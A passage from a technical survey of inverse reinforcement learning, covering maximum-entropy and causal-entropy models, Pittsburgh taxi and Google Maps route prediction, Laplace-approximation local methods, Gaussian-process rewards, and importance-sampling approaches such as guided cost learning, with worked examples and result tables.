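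The probability of each turn is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the V of every intermediate segment and leaves exp(w·f(τ) − V(start)). This is the maximum-entropy probability with Z = exp V(start), so the recursion has summed over all the routes without listing any. A second, forward pass starts with all the probability on the first segment, moves it one step at a time according to π, and adds up the expected number of visits to each segment, D(s). The model's feature counts are Σ D(s)φ(s).

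Bayesian IRL had used a simpler model, in which the probability of a turn is proportional to exp Q*(s,a), where Q* is the value of the turn if driving is perfect from then on. The two models differ when there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The simpler model divides the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is less attractive if the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of one block they pass, because that trivial variation raises the predicted traffic on their shared road from a half to two thirds of the total.

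Transport researchers have long worked on this problem of overlapping routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews their corrections and shows that recursive logit, a standard route-choice model in transport research, uses the same soft Bellman recursion as the maximum-entropy model. In recursive logit, drivers choose the best option, but the value of each option depends partly on random factors that the analyst cannot observe. V is then the expected value of the best option.

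### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road graph had over 300,000 segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 transitions. Each destination defines a slightly different MDP, since the trip ends there, but all the MDPs share one set of weights. The 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. To save time, they compared each training route with a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of with every possible route.

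The task was to predict the route from its start and destination.

| Method | Share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, with a fixed speed for each road | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model of Bayesian IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The routes predicted by the maximum-entropy model matched six percentage points more of the distance driven than the fastest route did, but only one point more than the turn-by-turn model's predictions. Its advantage over the turn-by-turn model was larger in describing how drivers vary, since it assigned the held-out routes nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average. Nearly half of the trips still departed from its predicted route over more than a tenth of their length.

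### When the outcome of an action is random

On a road graph, a driver who turns left always reaches the street on the left. In other problems, the same action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation for these problems multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions, but it can be very inaccurate.

Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a total reward of −4, or a short cut over a level crossing. The short cut's total reward is −1 if the crossing is open and −10 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. Its expected reward is −5.5, so a sensible driver would usually avoid it. The 2008 approximation gives the short cut a weight of 0.5e^−1 + 0.5e^−10 ≈ 0.184 and the safe road a weight of e^−4 ≈ 0.018, so the predicted probability of the short cut is 91%. Almost all of the short cut's weight comes from the case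 where the crossing is open, as though the driver could choose that outcome. Gleave and Toyer describe the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

The remedy came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Their model maximises only the entropy of the driver's actions, each conditioned on what she has seen so far. In the words of *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes the "bonus entropy" that the environment's own randomness contributes. The recursion changes in one place, where an ordinary expectation over next states replaces V(s'):

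Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The short cut now has Q = −5.5 and the safe road has Q = −4, so the probability of taking the short cut falls to 18%. When every transition is certain, the expectation has a single term and the two models are identical. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that their model has the smallest worst-case log loss of all predictors that use only past information and are given the feature expectations.

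One test of the maximum causal entropy method used a simulated helicopter and five imperfect hovering flights of 100 steps each. A controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the recorded flights optimal. The optimal controller for the cost learned with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The helicopter's state is continuous, but the recursion could be solved exactly with a few matrices because the simulated dynamics were linear with Gaussian noise and the cost was quadratic. Most continuous problems have no such exact solution, and the partition function becomes an integral that later methods estimate by sampling or approximate near each demonstration.

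### Neural-network rewards and the price of a gradient step

The gradient does not require a linear reward. If the reward R(s) comes from a neural network with parameters θ, the chain rule gives

Σ (D_E(s) − D(s)) ∂R(s)/∂θ, summed over all states,

where D_E(s) is how often the experts visited state s and D(s) is how often the model expects a visit. Where the experts went more often than predicted, training raises the reward, and because the parameters are shared, it also tends to rise in states with similar features. For a linear reward, ∂R(s)/∂w is the feature list φ(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature counts.

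Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks in this way on small grids. In one test, each cell was randomly coloured red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. Any single cell's colour gives little information about this reward, so a weighted sum of colours cannot represent it. The network recovered the reward accurately from demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random, and outperformed both the linear model and a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that infers rewards from similar examples. On an easier test, where rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well.

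Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification from matching feature counts no longer applies when the reward is nonlinear. The more flexible model still has a maximum-likelihood interpretation, and it appears to work well in practice.

Using a neural network also doesn't make the forward problem smaller. Every gradient step in Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation over all states and then propagates the policy through them. This took little computation on their object-based grid, which had 32 × 32 = 1,024 states. On the Pittsburgh graph, a sweep covers 900,000 transitions and takes about a millisecond at a billion terms a second, but the equation must be solved separately for each destination. A soft sweep takes as long as an ordinary one, so the three-car motorway grid is still too large to solve.

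### Routing in Google Maps

The Google Maps road graph has about 200 million segments. With three turns per segment, as in Pittsburgh, one sweep would take 0.6 seconds at the same speed. Each sweep carries information back from the destination by one segment, and the average recorded drive is about 100 segments long, so processing a single trip would take at least a minute. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) reports training on 110 million trips. At that rate, one pass through them would take two centuries.

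Barnes and colleagues had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies would need an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination. A reward needs only one number for each turn. Google can compute and store these numbers in advance, then answer each request with an ordinary shortest-path search.

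To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one in parallel. They also compressed the graph. Graphics processors work best on regular arrays, which give every segment as many exit slots as the segment with the most exits, so most slots stay empty. They split the few segments with many exits into several with fewer, and merged any segment with a single exit into the next one, since the driver has no choice there. Merging adds up the features of the joined segments, which is exact for a linear reward and approximate for a neural network. In their test areas, the two steps cut the graph from about 124,000 nodes to 85,000 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

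A better starting point also saves training time. The original recursion starts with no information except at the destination. Barnes and colleagues start with the reward of the best single route from each segment, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, computes quickly. Because the soft value sums over all routes, the best route's reward is a lower bound on it, and is closer to it than the original starting point. This version, which they call MaxEnt++, trained 16% faster without losing accuracy.

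### A careful policy nearby and a cheap planner beyond

Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, uses the soft recursion only for the next few turns. For each recorded trip it does the following:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, H sweeps of the soft Bellman equation produce a policy that assigns a probability to every turn.
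3. From each segment of the recorded route, the algorithm follows this probabilistic policy for H steps and the best route after that.
4. It compares the result with what happens if the driver's actual turn comes first and the same policy supplies the remaining steps. The difference in expected visits, multiplied by ∂R/∂θ, is the gradient.

The horizon H sets how many turns the algorithm treats as random before it assumes the driver plans perfectly, and particular values of H recover earlier methods. With H = 0, the algorithm compares the driver's turn followed by the best route from there with the best route from where she was. When these comparisons are summed along the trip, everything cancels except the recorded route and the best route from the start, which gives the update of maximum margin planning once the reward includes the margin. With H = 1, only the next turn is random, as in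 Bayesian IRL. With unlimited H, the algorithm is MaxEnt++. In the tests, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than the original maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing many nearby options and approximating farther ahead.

A finite horizon also keeps the sum over routes finite, which the full recursion does not guarantee. Suppose that a driver can circle back to the same junction in two ways, each with a reward of −c. There are 2^n ways to make n circuits, each with weight e^(−cn), so the sum over all routes is finite only if 2e^(−c) is below 1, which requires c to exceed about 0.69. If c is smaller, all the probability goes to endless circling. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved that this happens when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated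 rewards, with the destination left out, exceeds 1.

### How much the routes improved

The baseline was Google's predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The baseline's best route exactly matched the driven one on 42.8% of trips worldwide. The learned reward, which took 1.4 years of GPU time to train, raised that to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The gain was about 24% for scooters and other two-wheelers, but Barnes and colleagues could test those in only nine metropolitan areas.

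The table uses the same nine areas to show where the improvement came from. It gives the share of car trips matched exactly, compared with 42.7% for the hand-tuned baseline.

| Reward model (parameters worldwide) | Maximum margin | Bayesian IRL | Maximum entropy | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (3,900) | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network (144,000) | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
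| One weight per road segment (360 million) | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus segment weights | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice among the three probabilistic algorithms. Moving from a linear reward to the richest one gained about five points, while the receding horizon beat maximum entropy by 0.23 points on 360,000 test trips (p = 0.051, from a test that Barnes and colleagues consider conservative). The receding horizon's main benefit is therefore speed. Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy also performed almost equally, so splitting probability at each junction, despite the objection to it, made little practical difference on these roads.

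Most of the gain came from giving every road segment its own weight, which is close to the table of separate rewards that features were meant to replace. This works here because the trips cover the network densely. But a weight on one street carries no information about any other street, and some weights help routing by correcting errors in the map, not because they reflect drivers' preferences. Barnes and colleagues show a Nottingham road that the map wrongly marked as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used it anyway, and training gave the segment a large positive correction that cancelled the error.

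The trips also came from people who were using navigation at the time, so their choices probably reflect the app's earlier recommendations as well as their own preferences.

### Later work on route choice

No published study appears to have exceeded this scale. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this application as the largest published real-world use of IRL, and Tran and colleagues, whose literature search ran to the same month, use it as their example of industrial scale. More recent research has mostly made rewards depend on context. Tran and colleagues cite Zhao and Liang (2023), who predicted routes to destinations absent from the training data, and studies that infer rewards for whole days of activities and travel from phone records and surveys.

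These studies provide much less evidence that a learned reward predicts what drivers do when something changes, such as a new toll or a closed road, or that it transfers from one city's network to another. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike paying, but she may also have a child to drop at school, lack information about the road, or be avoiding congestion. A gap in the GPS record can also make it look as if she took a detour. A flexible reward can fit the recorded route whichever explanation is true, but how she would respond to a higher toll depends on the explanation. If many drivers change their routes together, travel times change too, so predicting the result also requires a model of congestion.

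## Using only the neighbourhood of each demonstration

A driver's pedals and steering wheel move continuously, so the partition function for her driving is an integral over every possible sequence of movements, and dividing the states and actions into bins would bring back the curse of dimensionality. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided the bins by considering only how the total reward changes close to what the expert actually did. (Inverse optimal control is another name for IRL.)

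Their method assumes that every action has a certain outcome. The starting state and the list of actions, u, then determine the whole trajectory, so the total reward is a function r(u) of the actions alone. If a computer records a 13-second drive ten times a second, with one number for acceleration and one for steering, u is a list of d = 260 numbers. The maximum-entropy model gives it the probability density

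P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ,

where ũ ranges over all possible lists of actions.

### A Gaussian in place of the partition function

The first step is to approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u).

The gradient g lists how fast the total reward changes with each action. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves.

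If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this quadratic is a multiple of a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution. Its integral has an exact formula:

∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ ≈ exp( r(u) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g ) · (2π)^(d/2) / √|−H|,

where |−H| is the determinant of −H. When this replaces the partition function, r(u) cancels, and the log-likelihood of the demonstration is

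log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The learner looks for the reward weights that maximize the sum of the expression over all demonstrations.

The first term is zero if the demonstration is at a peak of the total reward and negative otherwise. Its size is the extra reward the expert could have collected by moving to the top of the fitted quadratic. The second term grows as the reward falls away more steeply around the demonstration. Steepness matters because a flat reward makes many other trajectories nearly as good, and the model then spreads its probability over them. The last term is constant. The most likely reward is therefore one that puts the demonstration on a sharp peak.

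Suppose that a driver makes a single choice, how far to press the accelerator, and presses it to u = 0.8. One feature penalises the distance from full throttle and the other penalises fuel use:

r(u) = −θ₁(u − 1)² − θ₂u².

At 0.8 the gradient is 0.4θ₁ − 1.6θ₂ and the second derivative is −2(θ₁ + θ₂). With weights (4, 1), the gradient is zero and the second derivative is −10, so the log-likelihood is ½ log 10 − ½ log 2π ≈ 0.23. With weights (1, 1), the best choice would have been 0.5. The gradient is then −1.2 and the second derivative is −4, so the log-likelihood is −0.18 + ½ log 4 − ½ log 2π ≈ −0.41, and the learner ranks (4, 1) higher.

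But multiplying those weights by ten keeps the peak at 0.8 and makes it sharper, which raises the log-likelihood to 1.38, and larger factors raise it without limit. One noiseless demonstration therefore cannot fix the scale of the reward. If the driver instead presses the accelerator to 0.7 on one occasion and 0.9 on another, the variation fixes the scale. The best-fitting Gaussian then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to weights of exactly (40, 10).

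Some local methods, such as the one in *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems*, rely only on necessary conditions for optimality, the simplest of which is a zero gradient. That condition gives the ratio of 4 to 1 in this example, but the weights (−4, −1) also satisfy it, and they put the driver at a local minimum of the reward. The Laplace formula is undefined there because it takes the logarithm of a negative determinant, which makes it hard to find starting weights for the search. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves downwards equally in all directions, double its weight until every demonstration is at a local maximum of the reward, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero.

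### From cubic to linear cost

Calculating H⁻¹g directly takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 18 million for the 13-second drive. That is manageable, but doubling the length of the drive multiplies the number of operations by eight. The learner also repeats the calculation for every demonstration each time it changes the weights.

The order of events in time allows a cheaper calculation. An action affects the reward directly and also through every later state. Let A_t describe how the state x_t responds to a small change in the previous state, and B_t how it responds to a small change in the action u_t. Working backwards from the last step, the learner computes

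λ_t = ∂r/∂x_t + A_{t+1}ᵀ λ_{t+1}, and g_t = ∂r/∂u_t + B_tᵀ λ_t.

Here λ_t is the effect of a small change in x_t on all future reward, so a single pass gives the whole gradient.

The Hessian is harder to compute because it includes the curvature of the dynamics. Turning the wheel, for example, has more effect on the car's position if the driver accelerated earlier. Levine and Koltun drop the curvature terms, which treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstration. The remaining terms have a regular structure, so one backward and one forward pass give both H⁻¹g and |−H| in time proportional to the length of the trajectory. In their tests, the method gave similar results with and without this simplification.

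In *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine write this calculation as a soft Bellman recursion. With linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, Q is quadratic in the action at every step, so V(x) = log ∫ exp Q(x,u) du has an exact formula. The linear model only has to hold near the demonstration, unlike in Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's helicopter test.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

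Suppose a driver likes to go fast but slows down near police cars. If her reward is a weighted sum of her speed and her distance from the nearest police car, an extra kilometre per hour is worth the same everywhere, so the reward doesn't explain why she slows down. An engineer could add a feature that combines speed and distance, but would first have to realise that the combination matters.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the learner find such combinations. It chooses n inducing points, each of which is a set of feature values, such as a speed of 120 km/h with a police car 50 metres ahead. It learns a reward y_i for each point and fills in the rest by similarity:

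r(f) = k(f)ᵀK⁻¹y, with similarity k(f,f') = β exp( −½ Σ λ_j (f_j − f'_j)² ).

The vector k(f) lists the similarities between the features f and the inducing points, and K holds the similarities among the inducing points. Situations with nearly the same features get nearly the same reward. The learner also fits a relevance λ_j for each feature and ignores features whose relevance is close to zero. Other terms in the objective penalise needlessly complicated rewards.

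The 2011 method placed inducing points at the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations and added some random states. Levine and Koltun use only points along the demonstrated paths, where the examples carry the most information. Inverting K takes on the order of n³ operations, regardless of the number of states. At a state far from every inducing point, all the similarities are close to zero, so the inferred reward is also close to zero, regardless of how the expert values that state.

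On 32 × 32 grids of coloured objects, where the reward depended on the distances to two of the colours, the Gaussian process did as well as the true reward once it had 16 demonstrations of eight steps each. It also did well on newly generated grids, while the linear maximum-entropy method did consistently worse. Another task, set on a motorway, called for driving fast but slowing down near police. Levine and colleagues found that the Gaussian process correctly learned from a person's driving to penalise speeding near police cars, which the competing methods did not capture accurately. The 2011 method still solved the soft Bellman equation over all states, but combining the Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation removed that step.

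### Good turns on a bad route

A trajectory is locally optimal if no small change to it would increase its total reward, although a very different trajectory may be much better. For example, a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. A method that assumes global optimality must then find a reward under which the long route is best, and may infer that she dislikes something along the shorter one. The Laplace approximation ignores the shorter route, so the reward it infers does not have to favour the long one.

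Levine and Koltun tested this with an agent moving continuously on a plane. The reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits, and it penalised large steps. The learner's features were 25 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions and the squared step size. Some demonstrations were globally optimal. Others were locally optimal, produced by improving a random list of actions until no small change helped. The score was the true reward lost when the agent followed the best path under the learned reward from 32 new starting points. The linear and Gaussian process versions of the method both converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of demonstration, but the linear version needed fewer demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method on a grid did not converge to the correct behaviour even with 64 locally optimal demonstrations.

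The next test used flat robot arms with two to eight links. Each link has an angle and a velocity, so the state has 4 to 16 dimensions. The grid method was intractable with three links, whereas the local method's processing time grew moderately up to eight links and the learned reward hardly got worse. However, the true reward depended only on the position of the arm's tip and the size of the torques, and the features described exactly these quantities. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle complicated dynamics, but not that it can learn a complicated reward in 16 dimensions. In a two-link test where the features were just the tip's two coordinates, only the Gaussian-process version learned the reward.

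### Three styles of driving

Levine and Koltun's simulated car, unlike Abbeel and Ng's motorway car, had continuous controls for the accelerator, brakes and steering, and its state included its position, orientation and velocities. The Gaussian-process version learned from sixteen 13-second examples of human driving in three styles. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver went fast but kept well clear of them, and the tailgater followed closely behind. The features were speed, distance from the centre of the lane, and smooth bump-shaped functions around the front, back and sides of other cars.

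The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers compared the learned driving with human drives that began in the same states and had not been used in training. The times below are how long the car spent within two car lengths of another car, either behind it or in front. They are evidently totals over several drives, since each example lasted only 13 seconds.

| Style | Driving | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
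|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The learned rewards were high in front of other cars for the aggressive driver, low around them for the evasive driver and high behind them for the tailgater. Average speeds matched within 1 km/h for the first two styles. The learned tailgating policy was 15% slower than the human and never spent time close in front of another car, possibly because its reward made it worthwhile to stay behind the same car indefinitely, while the human sometimes overtook. Levine and Koltun describe the learned and human statistics as similar, which is fair for the overall styles, but the evasive policy spent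 60% longer close behind other cars than the human did. These totals don't measure whether the car did the right thing at the right moment. Researchers later used the same approximation to model how drivers react to a robot car.

### What a local method misses

The method needs features with derivatives. A feature that is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise is flat on both sides of the jump, so it adds nothing to g or H, and the demonstrations provide no information about its weight. The smooth bumps around other cars avoid this problem.

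Ignoring distant alternatives also loses information when the expert has considered them. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left when passing on the right would be equally good. The true partition function is then about twice the local estimate. This error matters because it varies between candidate rewards. A reward under which passing on the right is far better can get exactly the same local score, even though it makes the driver's choice very unlikely. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods which assume global optimality can learn more from each demonstration when the assumption is true.

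Their formulation also requires deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps. Park and Levine kept these restrictions but applied the method to a much larger system, a simulated human body with 29 degrees of freedom, using motion-capture recordings of a person running. With the learned reward, the body ran similarly to the person. After a sideways push of 5,000 newtons lasting a tenth of a second, it recovered with a large sideways step. A controller designed to reproduce the recorded poses instead slid sideways with implausibly large torques. A simple hand-written reward for balance, speed and low effort produced a tumbling gait. Park and Levine designed detailed features for the feet, joints and arms, and they describe the results as preliminary.

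*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) allows random dynamics, an expert who sees the world imperfectly, and recordings of her movements but not her control signals. The method still linearises around the demonstration and uses a fixed horizon. On simulated arm movements, the median relative error in the inferred parameters was 0.11, compared with 0.93 for a maximum-entropy method that did not model imperfect perception. In another test, the agent approached a light only to see its own position better. The 2023 method attributed this to poor vision, while the maximum-entropy method inferred a preference for that side of the room. The main tasks had only four unknown parameters, and Straub and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to many more. *Receding Horizon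 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also handles noisy systems. It matches the demonstrations over short moving windows and needs only a black-box model of the dynamics.

A different approach restores global optimality. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, search for reward weights and a value function V together. They require

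V(s) − R(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] ≥ 0

for every state and action, and make the left-hand side as small as possible at the demonstrated states and actions. If it is zero there, no alternative is better, near or far. An extra constraint excludes rewards that make every action optimal. The horizon is infinite, the dynamics can be random, and the features must vary continuously but need not be differentiable. The problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

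Wang and colleagues approximate the functions with polynomials to enforce the inequality everywhere, which limits the size of problem they can handle. A polynomial of degree 10 has 286 coefficients for an inverted pendulum, with three variables (angle, velocity and control), but 646,646 for the three-car motorway model, with ten quantities and two controls. On the pendulum, about 100 samples reduced the error in the weights to between 2% and 5%, depending on the degree. Their test systems had one or two state variables, and they leave larger ones to future work. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the guarantees to deterministic dynamics and to recordings with measurement noise of a known distribution.

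In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) warn that sampling only near a demonstration may miss informative alternatives. Their algorithm uses an optimal-control solver to find a good trajectory for the current weights, compares it with the demonstration, adjusts the weights and repeats. In simulations of a point that had to reach a target past one, four or five obstacles, it converged in at most six rounds. A method that sampled near the demonstration did not learn to avoid the obstacles. Each round of their algorithm requires solving a forward problem again, though only for single trajectories and not for every state.

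## Sampling trajectories to train neural-network cost functions

The learner can run some policy, in a simulator or on a real machine, and estimate the partition function from the resulting trajectories instead of expanding the reward around each demonstration. The policy will rarely produce trajectories in the proportions that the maximum-entropy model requires, so the learner has to reweight them, a technique called importance sampling.

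### Estimating the partition function from samples

Let r(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory and q(τ) the probability density with which the sampling policy produces it. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the partition function into an average:

Z = ∫ exp(r(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · exp(r(τ))/q(τ) dτ ≈ (1/M) Σ w_j, with w_j = exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j),

where the sum runs over M sampled trajectories. If the sampler produces one kind of trajectory twice as often as another, dividing by q makes each of them count half as much.

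The same weights give the gradient. The demonstrations supply its first part directly, and the learner estimates the second part, the model's average of ∂r/∂θ, as

Σ w_j ∂r(τ_j)/∂θ / Σ w_j.

Each step therefore lowers the reward of the samples with large weights the most.

Suppose that three sampled drives have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and densities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weights are e²/0.5 ≈ 14.8, e/0.3 ≈ 9.1 and 1/0.2 = 5, or 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17 as shares of the total. A standard measure of how many samples really contribute is the effective sample size,

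(Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j².

According to *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on sampling-based control, the effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Here it is about 2.6. If the best drive had a density of only 0.01, its weight would be 739, or 98% of the total. The effective sample size would then fall to about 1, and the gradient would depend almost entirely on that drive.

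A sampler with such a low density there will usually miss the best drive. The other two drives alone have an effective sample size of 1.8 out of a possible 2, which looks good even though the estimate leaves out the most important trajectory. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one does not show that the samples cover every good trajectory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate of Z is unbiased as long as q is positive everywhere, but this only means that the errors cancel over many repetitions, and a learner may have just one small batch.

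Long trajectories make the problem worse, because q(τ) is a product of one factor per step. If one trajectory's weight grows by a factor of 1.1 per step relative to another's, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which addresses the same problem in training language models, notes that practical systems often cap extreme weights, even though this introduces some bias.

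The ideal sampler has q(τ) proportional to exp(r(τ)). Every weight then equals Z, so a single sample is enough to estimate Z. But drawing from that distribution requires solving the soft forward problem for the current reward, the calculation that sampling was meant to avoid.

### Reweighting samples from a fixed policy

The simplest choice is to sample once from a fixed policy and reweight the same trajectories whenever the reward changes. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy, which gives each trajectory a probability Q(τ). Among all distributions P that match the expert's feature counts to within a tolerance, they choose the one with the smallest relative entropy,

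Σ P(τ) log( P(τ)/Q(τ) ),

which measures how far P departs from Q. A calculation like the one for maximum entropy gives P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where θ now holds the feature weights. The tolerance is wider when there are fewer demonstrations, and it pulls each weight towards zero.

The method does not need to know the transition probabilities. Write Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ), where D multiplies the probabilities of all the state transitions along the trajectory and U multiplies the baseline policy's probabilities for the actions. If the samples come from another policy π, their probability is D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) multiplies that policy's action probabilities. The importance weight is then

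D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / ( D(τ)π(τ) ) = ( U(τ)/π(τ) ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

D cancels because the sampled trajectories already contain the random outcomes in the right proportions. The learner only has to run a policy and record the features and each action's probability. If the baseline and the sampler are the same policy, the weight is exp(θ·f(τ)).

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) shows that this method and the original maximum-entropy model can both be understood as minimising relative entropy. With a uniform baseline, the formula for P is the same as Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation, so the method's predictions at the level crossing would be just as risk-seeking.

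Boularias and colleagues compared their method, relative entropy IRL, with a maximum-entropy learner that first had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, both methods found rewards close to the true one, although the maximum-entropy learner was given the set of states that could follow each action. On a 50 × 50 grid, its estimated model was so inaccurate that it failed to recover the high reward at the goal, and its policy earned an average reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the expert's on that grid with only ten random trajectories as samples.

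Their continuous test was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. The method learned a reward from ten successful human attempts, using 290 features. Once it had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policies for that reward succeeded every time. A sample-based version of maximum margin planning needed more trajectories. The task was easier than the number of features suggests, because one feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup. The policy search also started from slightly altered human movements, since a global search was infeasible.

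### Improving the sampler while learning the cost

A fixed sampler becomes less useful as the reward changes, because the trajectories that matter under the new reward may be ones it hardly ever produces. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore train the sampler and a neural-network cost together. Since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, the model is p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z. Their loop has four steps:

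1. The robot runs its current controller a few times (five in the simulations) and adds the trajectories to all those collected earlier.
2. Stochastic gradient steps update the cost, using small batches of demonstrations and samples.
3. A regression on the latest trajectories gives a local linear model of the robot's dynamics.
4. A standard optimal-control calculation with this model improves the controller for the new cost, but limits how far it may move from the old one.

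The initial controller is either random or fitted to the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that the controller never has to be optimal for the current cost, because importance weights correct for an imperfect sampler. Each round therefore only has to improve the controller slightly, rather than solve the forward problem in full. The limit in step 4 also keeps the controller from adapting too closely to errors in an early cost.

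The controller minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. The ideal result is q(τ) proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which is the best possible sampler. Without the entropy term, the controller would converge on a single best trajectory. Finn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew. When they removed the entropy term, the method reproduced the average trajectory but none of the variation around it. It greatly overestimated the variation when they removed the importance weights, which some earlier methods had also dropped.

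Since the samples come from many successive controllers, each sample's weight uses the average of all the controllers' densities. This prevents a very large weight on a trajectory that is rare under the latest controller but was common under an earlier one.

### Keeping the cost under control

The loss for the cost network is the average cost of the demonstrations plus the logarithm of the estimated Z. In a batch with one demonstration of cost c_D and one sample of cost c_S and density q_S, that is

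c_D + log( exp(−c_S)/q_S ) = c_D − c_S − log q_S.

A flexible network can lower c_D and raise c_S for ever, so the loss has no minimum. Finn and colleagues report that this happened often in practice with small batches. Their solution was to add the demonstrations to the samples. If q_D is the demonstration's density, the second term becomes

log ½( exp(−c_D)/q_D + exp(−c_S)/q_S ), which is at least −c_D − log(2q_D).

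The total loss can then never fall below −log(2q_D), because lowering the demonstration's cost also raises the estimate of Z. The density of human demonstrations is unknown, so Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to them. In the point-mass test, the Gaussian was only slightly less accurate than the true density. Mehrdad and colleagues also include the demonstration in the partition function, along with worse trajectories, which receive less weight the higher their cost.

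Adding the demonstrations does not stop the cost from varying wildly between neighbouring states, so Finn and colleagues use two further penalties. The first applies to demonstrations and samples and penalises changes in slope:

Σ [ (c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1}) ]².

The second applies only to demonstrations and penalises any step in which the cost rises by more than 1:

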